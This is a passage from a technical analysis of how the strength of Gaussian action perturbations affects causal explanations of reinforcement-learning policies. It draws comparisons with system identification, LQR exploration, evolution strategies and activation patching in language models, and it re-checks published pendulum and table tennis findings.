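An analyst who tests strengths of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, and tolerates falls in 5% of episodes, would choose 0.2. Ten thousand episodes at that strength would probably contain no falls, so the analyst would learn nothing from them about what makes the robot fall. The same number of episodes at 0.29 would contain about 550 falls. The analyst therefore needs to test closely spaced strengths near the point where performance collapses, and to choose the final strength accurately, because raising σ from 0.29 to 0.32 triples the number of falls.

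Even at 0.29, the 5% average loss comes from one in twenty episodes failing completely while the rest are unaffected. The average would be the same if every episode went slightly worse. An analyst who wants to explain failures might reasonably accept more of them than one who wants to explain ordinary walking.

Sparse rewards make the curve hard to measure. Suppose success earns 1 and failure 0, and the analyst wants to detect a 10% relative drop in the success rate. If the policy normally succeeds 90% of the time, about 120 episodes at each strength bring the expected drop to 1.96 standard errors. The PPO policy that Ou and colleagues tested on the muscle-driven body succeeded in only 3.4% of episodes, so detecting the same relative drop would take about 21,000 episodes at each strength. With fewer episodes, the analyst might miss a real drop and conclude that the policy is robust.

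The table tennis reward also comes only at the end of an episode, but it is more informative than success or failure. A robot that misses the ball is penalised by the smallest distance between ball and racket, and one that hits it earns a reward based on the landing point. A hit that lands very far from the target scores −0.2, while a miss by 5 centimetres scores −0.05, assuming distances are in metres. A perturbation can therefore raise the return by turning a badly aimed hit into a near miss. Plotting the share of balls hit alongside the average return would reveal this.

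A policy that already fails has little performance left to lose. For example, a pendulum policy that leaves the pendulum hanging at the bottom loses 9.9 per step. If perturbations sent the pendulum spinning at the simulator's top speed of 8 radians per second, the squared angle would average 3.3 and the velocity penalty would be 6.4, for a loss of about 9.7 per step. The degradation curve would barely show the change from hanging still to spinning at full speed.

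For such a policy, the analyst usually learns more by asking which shifts would help. A threshold on lost return can't limit σ, so the analyst might instead raise σ until some episodes clearly improve. The analyst should present the resulting ω-map as an explanation of possible improvements, because it would be a poor guide to what the policy normally does.

### Trading information against cost in control engineering

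Control engineers have worked on this problem for longer. In system identification, they estimate the equations that govern a machine by adding a test signal to its inputs and recording the response. The signal disturbs production while the experiment runs, so they have reason to keep it small.

Early work on designing these experiments capped the strength of the signal and looked for the most informative one within the cap. Bombois, Scorletti and colleagues (2006), in *Least costly identification experiment for control*, turned the problem round. They fix how well the final controller must perform and look for the cheapest experiment that yields a good enough model. The cost can be the duration of the experiment, the loss of performance that the signal causes, or a combination of the two. Forgione (2013) writes the two approaches side by side, with $V$ for control performance and $E$ for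 the size of the perturbation:

$$\max V \ \text{ such that } E \le \bar E, \qquad\qquad \min E \ \text{ such that } V \ge \bar V.$$

The rule of Kekić and colleagues is closer to the older approach because it uses roughly the strongest perturbation that the policy can tolerate, regardless of how much information the explanation needs. *Least Disturbing Closed-Loop Identification Experiment for Control* (Bombois, Scorletti and Van den Hof, 2005) applies the least-costly idea to a system that a controller is already running. This is the closest parallel to perturbing a trained policy because the controller, like the policy, reacts to the disturbances while the experimenter measures their effects.

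*Optimizing the Driving Profile for Vehicle Mass Estimation* (2025) sets out three versions of the problem: the shortest experiment, the cheapest one, and the most accurate one within a cost limit. All of them use the condition

$$P^{-1} \ge \gamma\, \chi^2_\alpha(n)\, J''_{\text{app}}(\theta_0).$$

$P$ is the covariance matrix of the estimated parameters, so its inverse measures the information in the data. The matrix $J''_{\text{app}}(\theta_0)$ describes how quickly errors in estimating the true parameters $\theta_0$ harm the intended application, so the condition requires precise estimates only where errors would harm it. The factor $\gamma$ sets the required accuracy, and $\chi^2_\alpha(n)$ sets the confidence level for $n$ parameters.

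The single-action example can take all three forms, with the standard error of $g$ in place of the full condition:

| Aim | Requirements | Best σ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest episodes | Standard error 0.1, loss at most 0.25 | 0.5 | 10,250 episodes |
| Smallest loss | Standard error 0.1, 40,000 episodes | 0.25 | Loss of 0.063 per episode |
| Greatest precision | 10,000 episodes, loss at most 0.25 | 0.5 | Standard error 0.101 |

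For explaining a policy in a simulator, aiming for the smallest loss makes the most sense. The analyst decides how small an effect the experiment must detect and how many episodes are affordable, then uses the weakest σ that is sufficient. If that σ exceeds the degradation threshold, the experiment can't answer the question as it stands. When the noise dominates, a suitable σ exists only if

$$N \ge \frac{s^2 h}{2\,\ell\,e^2},$$

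where $\ell$ is the tolerated loss and $e$ the required standard error. For a loss of 0.25 and a standard error of 0.1, that means about 10,000 episodes. An analyst with fewer has to reduce the noise, accept less precision or tolerate a larger loss.

*Optimal Centered Active Excitation in Linear System Identification* (2026) derives more general limits of this kind for linear systems, in the form of lower bounds on the amount of data that any method needs if its inputs average zero, as Gaussian perturbations do. It also gives an algorithm with a matching guarantee. The guarantee assumes that the experimenter can reset the system's state, which is easy in a simulator but often hard on a real machine.

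On a real machine, the total loss over the experiment may matter more than the loss per episode. In the table, going from 10,250 episodes at a σ of 0.5 to 40,000 at 0.25 cuts the loss per episode to a quarter, but the total stays at about 2,500. The total loss and the information about a slope are both proportional to $N\sigma^2$, so weaker perturbations spread the same loss over more episodes. For an action that the policy already gets right, halving σ takes sixteen times as many episodes and so quadruples the total loss. A robot's owner might therefore prefer a short experiment with strong perturbations, even though a long one with weak perturbations is better in a simulator.

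### Noise that pays for itself

In one well-studied problem, a learner must control a system while still finding out how it works, so it can weigh the cost of perturbations directly against their benefit. The linear-quadratic regulator has the dynamics

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the state, $u_t$ the action and $w_t$ noise. The cost at each step is a quadratic function of the state and the action. If the learner knew the matrices $A$ and $B$, it could calculate the best controller, which has the form $u_t = Kx_t$.

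Without perturbations, data from a fixed controller of this form can be insufficient to determine $A$ and $B$. *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (2026) explains that the next state then depends on them only through $A + BK$. For example, in a system with one variable and $K = -0.5$, the state halves at each step whether $A = 1$ and $B = 1$ or $A = 1.5$ and $B = 2$, so recordings of the two systems look the same. Adding 1 to the action distinguishes the systems because it changes the next state by 1 in the first and by 2 in the second.

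*Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) analyses learners that add independent Gaussian noise to the controller's actions, as in the perturbation experiments. Over $T$ steps, the error in the estimated matrices is proportional to $1/(\sigma\sqrt{T})$, while the noise adds an amount proportional to $T\sigma^2$ to the total cost. The aim is to minimise regret, which is the learner's total cost minus the total cost the best controller would have incurred on average.

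The best σ depends on how much harm an estimation error does. For an earlier controller designed to be robust to errors in the model, the guaranteed extra cost per step is proportional to the error, so the total regret is roughly

$$\frac{\sqrt{T}}{\sigma} + T\sigma^2.$$

The two terms balance when σ² is proportional to $T^{-1/3}$, and the regret then grows as $T^{2/3}$. Mania and colleagues show that a simpler controller does better. It treats the estimated model as exact, an approach called certainty equivalence, and its extra cost is proportional to the square of the error. The regret becomes

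$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} + T\sigma^2,$$

which balances when σ² is proportional to $T^{-1/2}$ and grows only as $\sqrt{T}$. The learner can use weaker noise because small errors do less harm. However, the guarantee requires a more accurate model to begin with than the robust controller needs.

With certainty equivalence, running for 100 times as long lowers the best σ by a factor of about 3.2, because the learner uses the extra data to improve its estimates and can therefore use weaker noise. The σ at the first detectable drop falls by the same factor, but there the extra episodes go into measuring the degradation curve. If the number of episodes for the causal analysis stays the same, the smaller σ makes the standard error of a linear effect about 3.2 times as large.

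*Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (2020) established that more elaborate noise can't improve on the $\sqrt{T}$ growth in the worst case. But a growth rate doesn't determine how strong the noise should be in a particular experiment. *Optimal exploration strategies for finite horizon regret minimization in some adaptive control* (2022) notes that Gaussian noise with variance $\alpha/\sqrt{t}$ at step $t$ achieves the optimal rate. The rate is the same whether $\alpha$ is 0.1 or 10, even though the larger value makes the noise's standard deviation ten times as large, so the paper goes on to study experiments of a fixed length.

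These calculations work because the learner measures the harm from noise and the harm from ignorance in the same units, as lost performance. When the goal is an explanation, the two harms have no common unit, so no formula determines how much lost return a more precise ω-map is worth. Even in control engineering, how to balance them is unsettled when the experiment has to meet other requirements. The survey *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025) lists weighing information against degraded performance among the problems that still need principled methods.

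A learner can sometimes control a system without fully learning how the system works. *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* shows that when some actions aren't penalized, a certainty-equivalent learner can achieve regret that grows far more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$, even if the data under the best controller don't fully identify $A$ and $B$. An analyst who wants to know what a push of 1 unit does still has to distinguish a system that moves by 1 from one that moves by 2, which requires actions that vary independently of the state.

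## How the causal answer changes with strength

The perturbation strength σ affects how well an analyst can measure an effect. Unless the return curve is simple, σ also changes which effect the fitted model estimates, so two strengths can lead to opposite conclusions about the same action.

### A straight-line fit measures the smoothed return

Suppose the experimenter perturbs one action. Let $J(\delta)$ be the average return when that action receives the shift δ. The experimenter draws δ from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the analyst fits a straight line to the returns. With many episodes, the slope of the line is

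$$b_\sigma = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\delta\, J(\delta)]}{\sigma^2}.$$

A result called Stein's lemma gives this slope a simple meaning. The Gaussian density $p(\delta)$ has the derivative $p'(\delta) = -\delta\, p(\delta)/\sigma^2$, so $\delta\, p(\delta)$ equals $-\sigma^2 p'(\delta)$. Substituting this into the average and integrating by parts gives

$$\int \delta\, J(\delta)\, p(\delta)\, d\delta = -\sigma^2 \int J(\delta)\, p'(\delta)\, d\delta = \sigma^2 \int J'(\delta)\, p(\delta)\, d\delta.$$

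The boundary terms vanish as long as the return grows more slowly than the Gaussian density shrinks. Dividing by σ² leaves

$$b_\sigma = \mathbb{E}[J'(\delta)].$$

The fitted slope is therefore the average of the curve's slopes at all the shifts in the experiment. It is also the slope, at $c = 0$, of the smoothed return

$$J_\sigma(c) = \mathbb{E}[J(c + \delta)],$$

which is the average return when the experimenter adds a constant $c$ to the action on top of the random shifts.

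An analyst who wants to explain the unperturbed policy needs $J'(0)$ instead. Expanding $J'$ around zero shows how far apart the two are:

$$b_\sigma = J'(0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2 J'''(0) + \dots$$

If the return is a quadratic function of the shift, its third derivative is zero, so the slopes agree at every σ. That is why the single-action example in the previous section had one correct answer, $g = 1$, at every strength. For other curves, the slopes are sure to agree only when σ is small.

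Evolution strategies, a family of training methods, use the same formula. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017), training adds Gaussian noise to the parameters of the policy's network and moves them towards the changes that earned high returns. *A Scalable Finite Difference Method for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) writes the estimated direction as the average of return times standardised noise, divided by σ, which is the slope formula above. *Harnessing Bounded-Support Evolution Strategies for Policy Refinement* (2025) notes that this direction differs from the true gradient by an amount of order σ², and that a smaller σ reduces this bias but makes the estimate noisier.

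*Online Evolution Strategy for Flow-Matching VLA Policies via Self-Supervised Trajectory Distribution Optimization* (2026) is closer to the policy experiments because it adds the Gaussian noise to sequences of robot actions. It proves that weighting each perturbation by its feedback gives an unbiased estimate of the direction of improvement, but this improvement is in the expected feedback under perturbation, which is the smoothed quantity.

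### A slope that reverses while the average return stays flat

Consider an action whose shift changes the average return by

$$J(\delta) = \delta - \delta^3.$$

A small positive shift raises the unperturbed policy's return, with a slope of 1. The slope at a shift δ is $1 - 3\delta^2$, so the fitted slope is $1 - 3\sigma^2$. The average return is zero at every σ because positive and negative shifts of the same size are equally likely and have opposite effects.

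| σ | Average return | Spread of $J$ across shifts | Fitted slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| 0.58 | 0 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.16 | −2 |

At σ = 0.58, the perturbations change the return considerably, but the straight line is flat. At σ = 1, the line slopes in the wrong direction for improving the unperturbed policy. The degradation curve is flat throughout, so it doesn't show either problem.

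The cubic is unrealistic in that large negative shifts raise the return without limit, but a bounded curve behaves in much the same way. If $J(\delta) = \sin 2\delta - \sin\delta$, the slope at zero is again 1 and the average return is zero at every σ. The fitted slope crosses zero near σ = 0.68 and is −0.34 at σ = 1.

Any return curve is the sum of an even part, which is the same for δ and −δ, and an odd part, which changes sign. Gaussian shifts are symmetric, so the odd part averages to zero and the degradation curve depends only on the even part, while the fitted slope depends only on the odd part. The same holds for a sequence of shifts if all of them change sign together. A threshold on average return therefore can't guarantee that the fitted slope is valid for the unperturbed policy, however carefully the analyst measures the degradation curve.

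Adding $-\delta^3$ to the previous section's example leaves the average loss at σ², so a tolerated loss of 0.25 still gives a σ of 0.5. But the fitted slope at that σ is now 0.25, a quarter of the true value. At a σ of 1.26, which gave the most precise estimate before the change, the fitted slope would be about −3.7.

### What a nonlinear map can recover

The ω-map of Kekić and colleagues is nonlinear, so it can represent $\delta - \delta^3$ as a curve, and the analyst can then read the slope at the centre even if σ was 1. This works well when shifts at different steps act separately and there are enough data.

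Fitting one simple curve takes a manageable amount of data. If exogenous noise dominates, estimating the slope at zero alongside a cubic term takes 2.5 times as many episodes as fitting a straight line at the same σ, and including a fifth-power term as well takes 4.4 times as many. Halving σ multiplies by 64 the episodes needed to measure the cubic term, which describes the bend in the curve. With a small σ, the analyst gets nearly the right slope but can't tell where it stops applying.

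The kernels also limit how much detail the map can show near zero. On the pendulum, Kekić and colleagues make each kernel eight times as wide as the spacing between kernels. If the torque axis in their slides spans every shift, the spacing is about 0.12 newton metres and the width about 0.95, or two thirds of the estimated σ. The map tends to smooth out anything finer than that width. Because the kernels must cover the range of shifts, doubling σ would roughly double their width. The table tennis maps use 32 kernels, each as wide as the spacing, or about a third of σ.

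A more serious problem is that the ω-map adds up a separate contribution for each step. Suppose the return depends on the torque shift at step 10 and on the 74 other shifts as follows:

$$J(i) = i_{10}\Big(1 - 0.01 \sum_{s \neq 10} i_s^2\Big).$$

If the other torques are undisturbed, a positive shift at step 10 raises the return with a slope of 1. A shift of 1 newton metre at any one other step reduces that slope by 1%. But the experiment disturbs all 74 other steps at once, so the average slope is $1 - 0.74\sigma^2$, which is −0.56 at a σ of 1.45. The best curve the ω-map can fit for step 10 is a straight line with that average slope. More data or narrower kernels wouldn't help, because the policy's other actions are always disturbed in the data. The average return is again zero at every σ.

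The simple model of $Z$ and $Y$ averages further. It predicts that a sequence $i$ changes the average return by $\alpha\,\omega(i)$, one number for all starting positions, and it uses a single slope $\alpha$ for the whole range of $Z$. But a pendulum that barely reaches the top may gain a lot from a small improvement in $Z$, while one that gets there easily gains little. Stronger perturbations produce more episodes in which the pendulum barely reaches the top, so those episodes have more weight in the fit. A nonlinear τ-map could stretch parts of $Z$ to make the relation between $Z$ and $Y$ more linear, but the model also requires $Z$ to have the same Gaussian spread under every sequence, and a map that meets one requirement will often violate the other.

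### Choosing which interventions count

If the simple model were exact, a pair of maps would match the real system for every sequence, and the pair's consistency loss would be zero at any σ. With enough data, the perturbation strength would then not change the answer. When no exact pair exists, the answer depends on the distribution of perturbations, $P_I$, because the consistency loss is an average over it.

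In their earlier paper on the linear method, Kekić and colleagues acknowledge that the solutions "may depend on the choice of the prior", meaning $P_I$, and especially on which variables the experimenter perturbs. They present this as useful because users who know the subject can make the most relevant interventions more likely, and the explanation will then fit those interventions best.

That defence works if the analyst has particular disturbances in mind. If a robot's motor has torque errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 newton metres, perturbations of that size are the relevant ones. The defence doesn't justify choosing σ from the degradation curve, because a σ chosen that way depends on how much disturbance the policy can tolerate, not on which disturbances matter to the analyst. The threshold rule also gives a more robust policy stronger perturbations, so some of the differences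 between its ω-map and a fragile policy's may come from the difference in strength. Using one σ for both policies avoids this, even if that σ is below the threshold for one of them.

An analyst can legitimately make either of two causal claims:

- **About the policy as it runs:** a small change to this action, with everything else undisturbed, would change the return by so much. Someone who wants to correct the policy's mistakes needs this claim.
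- **About the policy under disturbance:** a small change to this action, while random shifts of strength σ affect all the perturbed actions, would change the average return by so much. Someone who will run the policy on unreliable hardware needs this one.

In the cubic example, the same change to the action has opposite effects with and without random shifts. Adding −0.1 to the undisturbed action lowers the return by about 0.1, but adding it while the action is also subject to random shifts with a σ of 1 raises the average return by about 0.2. It would be a mistake to measure the second effect in an experiment and report it as the first. A claim about the effect under disturbance also needs to include σ and whether the shifts are independent from step to step.

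If the policy normally samples its actions at random, "as it runs" already includes some smoothing. With a sampling standard deviation of 1, the slope in the cubic example would be −2 even with tiny added perturbations. That slope would be correct for the random policy, but not for one that always takes its mean action.

### Evolution strategies at different strengths

Experiments with evolution strategies have varied σ while holding the task fixed. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, argued that these methods maximise the average reward over perturbed parameters, not the reward of the unperturbed parameters at the centre. They tested this on landscapes where reward depended on two parameters.

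On one landscape, the reward rose towards a central peak, but the peak and a small area around it formed a hole where the reward was zero, the lowest in the landscape. With a σ of 0.16, the method settled in the middle of the hole, but most of the perturbed copies landed outside it and scored well. With a σ of 0.04, the method moved far enough from the hole for the perturbed copies to avoid it, and with a σ of 0.002 it settled at the edge. On a landscape with several small peaks on the way to a large one, a σ of 0.16 carried the method past the small peaks, but it got stuck on the last of them with a σ of 0.048 and on the first with 0.002.

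A larger σ did not always help. On a ridge that narrowed as it rose, a σ of 0.12 made the method stop early because too many perturbed copies fell off the sides.

Lehman and colleagues then trained neural networks with about 167,000 parameters to make a simulated humanoid walk. They compared an evolution strategy with a σ of 0.02, a genetic algorithm with a σ of 0.00224, and trust region policy optimisation, which doesn't perturb parameters. They took ten policies from each method, all earning about 6,000, then randomly perturbed each policy 1,000 times and ran 100 trials of each perturbed version. They measured robustness as the median perturbed reward divided by the unperturbed reward. At a σ of 0.02, the evolution strategy's policies were significantly more robust than those from either other method (p < 0.01), despite their similar unperturbed rewards.

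The humanoid comparison is weaker evidence about σ than the landscapes are, because the three methods differ in more than σ. Lehman and colleagues also had little freedom to use a smaller σ on the humanoid, since randomness in the task could have hidden its effects.

*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) questions how much the distinction matters for large networks. It argues that evolution strategies and finite differences, a standard way to estimate a slope from small changes, become equivalent as the number of parameters grows. It also finds no evidence in the literature that following the true gradient and following the smoothed one work well at different ranges of σ. But its argument compares the two methods at the same σ, and it agrees that their shared estimate approximates the unperturbed policy's gradient only when σ is small. It also points out that the whole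 perturbation is usually much larger than σ. For 75 independent action shifts, the perturbation's length is about 8.7σ, so a σ that looks small at each step may still move the policy far from its usual behaviour.

### Noise and realistic changes in language models

Researchers who study language models have compared Gaussian noise with more realistic interventions. They used activation patching, a method for finding the parts of a network that produce an answer. For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", they run the model normally and record its internal activity. They then corrupt the words "Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer answers "Paris", and repeat the corrupted run with the recorded activity of one component restored. If the model answers "Paris" again, that component probably matters.

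Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. One adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the key words, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. The other replaces the key words with similar ones, such as "The Colosseum", to produce an ordinary prompt with a different answer.

The choice between adding noise and swapping words changed which components looked important. On 145 pairs of factual prompts, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL, while swapping produced a much weaker one. Across settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise. In a task that asked a smaller model to continue a date range with a later year, the two methods picked out mostly different components. For addition and subtraction in another model, however, swapping gave peaks up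 to four times as strong as noise did.

Zhang and Nanda studied what causes GPT-2 small to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Certain components of the model find the right name and copy it to the output. On 500 normal prompts, these components gave the right name an average of 0.58 of their attention. With noise on the second "John", they attended almost equally to the right name (0.26) and the wrong one (0.21). Restoring the components that normally guide them fully recovered the model's preference for the right name after a word swap (1.04, where 1 is full recovery), but recovered only about half of it after noise (0.49). Noise also made one normally helpful component appear harmful.

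These results suggest that the noise damaged the mechanism as well as removing the information, though Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative. They varied the kind of corruption more than its strength, but *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) reports that the method is highly sensitive to strength. With slightly less noise than in the original work, the model can still give the right answer, which leaves nothing to restore, but enough noise to produce an effect may disrupt the mechanism. For a reinforcement-learning policy, the equivalent of a word swap might be an action that the policy itself takes in a similar state, although such swaps would provide no information about actions it never takes.

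Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three widely used intervention methods all pushed a network's internal activity away from its natural distribution, even though such methods often produce the expected behaviour. Some other experiments had multiplied the strength of an internal feature by up to 15.

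An intervention can be unnatural even when each part of it is ordinary. Grant and colleagues give the example of natural states that fill a circle of radius $r$. The points $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ are both natural, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second of the other gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the circle, about 1.41$r$ from its centre. Similarly, the policy may often use each of the 75 torques in a jagged sequence, even though no normal episode contains that sequence.

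According to Grant and colleagues, the departure is harmless if it doesn't affect the rest of the network, and harmful if it activates a pathway that the network doesn't normally use, especially when that pathway produces the behaviour the researcher expected. It can also change behaviour that the test doesn't measure. Whether it does harm depends on the claim. For example, if a strongly perturbed pendulum recovers by making a full rotation that it never makes in normal use, that episode is good evidence about how the policy handles large disturbances but poor evidence about how it normally balances the pendulum.

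### Repeating the analysis at several strengths

The most direct check is to run the experiment at several strengths, such as the chosen σ, half of it and a quarter of it, and see whether the conclusions change. For the comparison to be fair, the analyst should keep these things the same:

- the settings and random draws that stay fixed when measuring a degradation curve
- the centres and widths of the kernels, which would otherwise change with σ
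- the quantity compared, which should be $\alpha\,\omega(i)$, the predicted change in return, because the scale of $Z$ is arbitrary
- the range of shifts, which should be one that all the strengths cover well

Some of the difference between slopes estimated at different strengths will come from sampling error. For one step of the pendulum, with ten million independent episodes at each strength, the standard errors calculated earlier imply a standard error of about 0.010 per newton metre for the difference between the slopes at σ = 1.45 and σ = 0.725. A difference of more than about 0.02 per newton metre is therefore unlikely to be noise.

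If the slope changes roughly in proportion to σ², the analyst can estimate its value for the unperturbed policy from two strengths:

$$J'(0) \approx \frac{4\,b_{\sigma/2} - b_\sigma}{3}.$$

In the cubic example, the slope is −0.08 at a σ of 0.6 and 0.73 at 0.3, and the formula combines them to give exactly 1, the true value. The corrected estimate is less precise. With equal numbers of episodes, its standard error is 2.7 times that of the slope at the full σ. Measuring the slope at a third strength shows whether the σ² pattern holds. The correction also works when shifts at different steps interact, as long as the return is smooth enough for the same expansion.

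Running ten million episodes at each of three strengths would take about 450 core-hours for a pendulum policy and 10,200 for a table tennis policy. Training the maps would add about two GPU-hours per strength for the pendulum and five for table tennis.

An analyst can test a small reduction in σ without running new episodes, by giving more weight to the sequences that a smaller σ would have produced more often. With 75 independent shifts, lowering σ by 10% this way leaves the equivalent of about 25,000 of the 100,000 sequences. Lowering it by 20% leaves about 550, and halving it leaves effectively none, so larger changes require new data.

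If an effect keeps its sign and approximate size at every strength, the analyst has good reason to apply it to the policy both as it runs and under disturbances up to the largest σ tested. If the sign reverses, the analyst should report the effect together with the strengths at which it holds. An effect that appears only at the largest σ is harder to interpret, because at weaker strengths it may be absent or merely too small to detect. If the standard error at half the strength is small enough to reveal an effect of the same size, and none appears, the larger perturbations probably created it.

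## Which published findings depend on the strength

Kekić and colleagues report findings about two pendulum policies, A and B, and one table tennis policy. Two of these findings concern where the pendulum starts and how the ball arrives. The environment varies both by itself, so an analyst could establish these findings without perturbing any actions. Another finding, about how Policy B could do better, comes directly from the perturbations, so it could change with their strength, σ.

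| Finding | Source | Published check | What varies between episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A does better from one side | τ-map | Average return by starting side | Starting position |
| Some balls are harder to return | τ-map | Positions of 400 missed balls | Incoming ball |
| Swinging forward too early lowers the reward | τ-map | None reported | Incoming ball and perturbations |
| More negative torque would help Policy B | ω-map | Pendulum's position over time | Perturbations |

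### Policy A's better side

The τ-map for Policy A separates episodes in which the pendulum starts at the lower right and swings clockwise from those in which it starts at the lower left and swings counterclockwise. The first group has higher returns. Kekić and colleagues call this bias surprising because the starting angles are uniformly random and the task is symmetrical.

To check the finding, they compared average returns by starting angle. Pendulums that started in the left quadrant, between 45 and 135 degrees from upright, earned −30.38 on average, and those that started in the mirror-image quadrant on the right earned −28.01. Each average has a standard error of 0.04, so the difference of 2.37 is about 42 times its own standard error and can't plausibly be due to chance.

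The perturbations can't explain the difference either. Gaussian shifts are symmetric, so every sequence is as likely as its mirror image, and a policy that treated left and right alike would earn the same average return from both quadrants at any σ. The difference therefore shows that the policy treats left and right differently, even if the averages come from perturbed episodes. The size of the difference may still depend on σ, because under very strong perturbations random torques would largely determine the motion and the two averages would move closer together.

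With $n$ episodes from each quadrant, the standard error of the difference is

$$s\sqrt{2/n},$$

where $s$ is again the standard deviation of the return. Unlike the standard error of a torque effect, this one doesn't contain σ. The comparison also supports a causal claim without any perturbations, because the simulator chooses the starting position at random. Nothing else could have influenced both the starting position and the return.

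Repeating the comparison with unperturbed episodes would take less than one core-hour. If $s$ is 20, about 2,300 episodes from each quadrant would put a difference of 2.37 at four standard errors from zero. If $s$ is 63, the higher of the earlier estimates, it would take about 23,000 from each.

Kekić and colleagues conclude that the policy performs better clockwise than counterclockwise, which goes slightly beyond what their check shows. Gravity first pulls a pendulum that starts on the right clockwise, but a pendulum that needs several swings reverses direction on the way up and may reach the top from either side. An analyst could separate the effect of direction from that of starting side by starting pendulums at the bottom with equal speeds in opposite directions.

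They also plot the ten test episodes with the highest predicted returns and the ten with the lowest, and these episodes fit the two patterns. But they selected the episodes using the model's predictions, so the plot illustrates what the model learned, and the comparison of actual returns is better evidence.

### Balls that are hard to return

In the table tennis simulation, a ball gun launches each ball, and the robot can't affect the ball's path before hitting it. The τ-maps for the ball's position associate lower returns with balls that travel further towards the outer edge of the table and with balls that bounce closer to the net. An analyst could test both patterns at σ = 0 by grouping episodes by the ball's path and comparing the groups' returns.

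Kekić and colleagues instead checked these patterns by plotting the positions of 400 missed balls relative to the racket. More balls passed above the racket than below it, and more passed on the outer side than the inner, so the racket was often too low or not far enough out. The τ-maps for two of the arm's joints fit this account. Around the time of contact, angles near 45 degrees, which hold the racket fairly high and far out, contribute most to a high return. Larger angles, which bring the racket lower and closer to the robot's base, reduce the return.

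The plot is indirect evidence that some balls are harder to hit than others, because it includes only misses and measures their positions from the racket. A ball may pass above the racket because it bounced high or because the arm was in the wrong place. A more direct test would compare the hit rate for balls near the outer edge with the hit rate for the rest. With 400 balls in each group, hit rates of 80% and 90% would differ by four standard errors.

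Even that test might not identify what makes a ball difficult, because balls that bounce near the net may also differ in speed or height. The comparison would mix these effects unless the ball gun varied bounce position, speed and height independently.

A σ that is too small does not harm findings about the ball, but one that is far too large could hide them, because it is hard to tell which balls are difficult when the robot misses almost all of them.

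### Swinging too early

The robot swings its arm at the ball mainly with joint 0. The τ-map for this joint gives high values to episodes in which the arm swings back before the ball arrives and forward as it arrives, and low values to episodes in which the arm comes forward too early. This makes physical sense, but Kekić and colleagues report no separate check of it.

Unlike the ball's path, the arm's position depends on the perturbations. It also depends on the ball, because the policy observes the ball and moves the arm in response. An early swing could therefore coincide with a low return because a perturbation brought the arm forward early and caused a miss, or because certain balls both prompt an early swing and are hard to hit back. In the second case, delaying the swing might not help.

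The weaker the perturbations, the more the τ-map reflects the differences between balls. An analyst could rule out the ball as a common cause by launching the same ball many times with different perturbations and checking whether early swings are still associated with low returns.

The way Kekić and colleagues prepared the data creates another difficulty. An episode ends when the racket hits the ball, usually between steps 90 and 100. If the robot misses, it ends when the ball falls below the table, usually between steps 125 and 135. The method needs episodes of equal length, so the researchers padded each one with zeros up to step 150. Zeros in every variable at step 110 therefore usually mean that the robot hit the ball.

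The zeros can help a τ-map that covers these later steps predict the return, even though they result from the hit. The finding about the early swing comes from steps before contact, but the method fits the weights for all steps together, so weight on the later zeros could change the apparent importance of earlier movements. Refitting the map with only the steps before contact would show whether the finding changes.

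### When some candidate causes receive no shifts

A more general weakness of the τ-map in both tasks is that the experimenter shifts only actions, not states. The pendulum maps cover 225 variables (the angle, angular velocity and torque at each of 75 steps), but only the 75 torques receive shifts. In table tennis, the shifts apply to the eight actions at each step but not to the 22 numbers that describe the robot and the ball.

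Proposition 4.1, the 2025 result that an exact solution is unique, assumes that the experimenter can shift every candidate cause. In Proposition D.2 of the earlier paper on the linear method, Kekić and colleagues prove that if some candidate causes are never shifted, at least two different τ-maps can reach a consistency loss of zero.

They illustrate this with the chain $X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3 \to X_4$, where $X_4$ is the target. If the experimenter shifts $X_1$ and $X_2$ but not $X_3$, both $Z = X_2$ and $Z = X_3$ give exact solutions, because every shift reaches $X_4$ through both variables.

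A short calculation shows why there are exactly two linear solutions here. Let each variable equal the one before it plus independent noise, and let $U_3$ be the noise in $X_3$. Apart from scale, any weighted sum that responds to the shifts in the same way as the target has the form

$$Z = X_2 + cU_3.$$

A shift that raises $Z$ by 1 also raises the average of $X_4$ by 1. The simple model requires the same slope to describe the natural variation among episodes without shifts, so the covariance of $Z$ and $X_4$ must equal the variance of $Z$:

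$$\mathrm{Var}(X_2) + c\,\mathrm{Var}(U_3) = \mathrm{Var}(X_2) + c^2\,\mathrm{Var}(U_3).$$

This holds only if $c$ is 0, which gives $X_2$, or 1, which gives $X_3$.

Kekić and colleagues note that $X_3$ predicts the target better, but they prefer $X_2$ as a causal explanation because the experimenter shifted it. The consistency loss is zero for both solutions, so it can't justify that preference.

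The proposition doesn't apply directly to the pendulum. It assumes a linear system in which the unshifted variables lie between the shifted ones and the target, and don't influence the shifted ones. In an episode, states influence later actions, and the starting angle comes before every shift. But a similar example shows that the starting position can create the same ambiguity. Write the return as

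$$Y = P + G + W,$$

where $P$ is the part that the perturbations can change, $G$ is the part due to the starting position, and $W$ is other noise. Suppose the three parts are independent and Gaussian, and each perturbation sequence adds a fixed amount to $P$. The same calculation shows that $Z = P$ and $Z = P + G$ are both exact solutions. The loss therefore can't determine whether the starting position belongs in the high-level cause.

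If the ω-map doesn't fit the perturbations perfectly, the loss favours including the starting position. Suppose the map misses a part of the perturbations' effect on $P$, with a small standard deviation $q$ across sequences. The resulting loss is about

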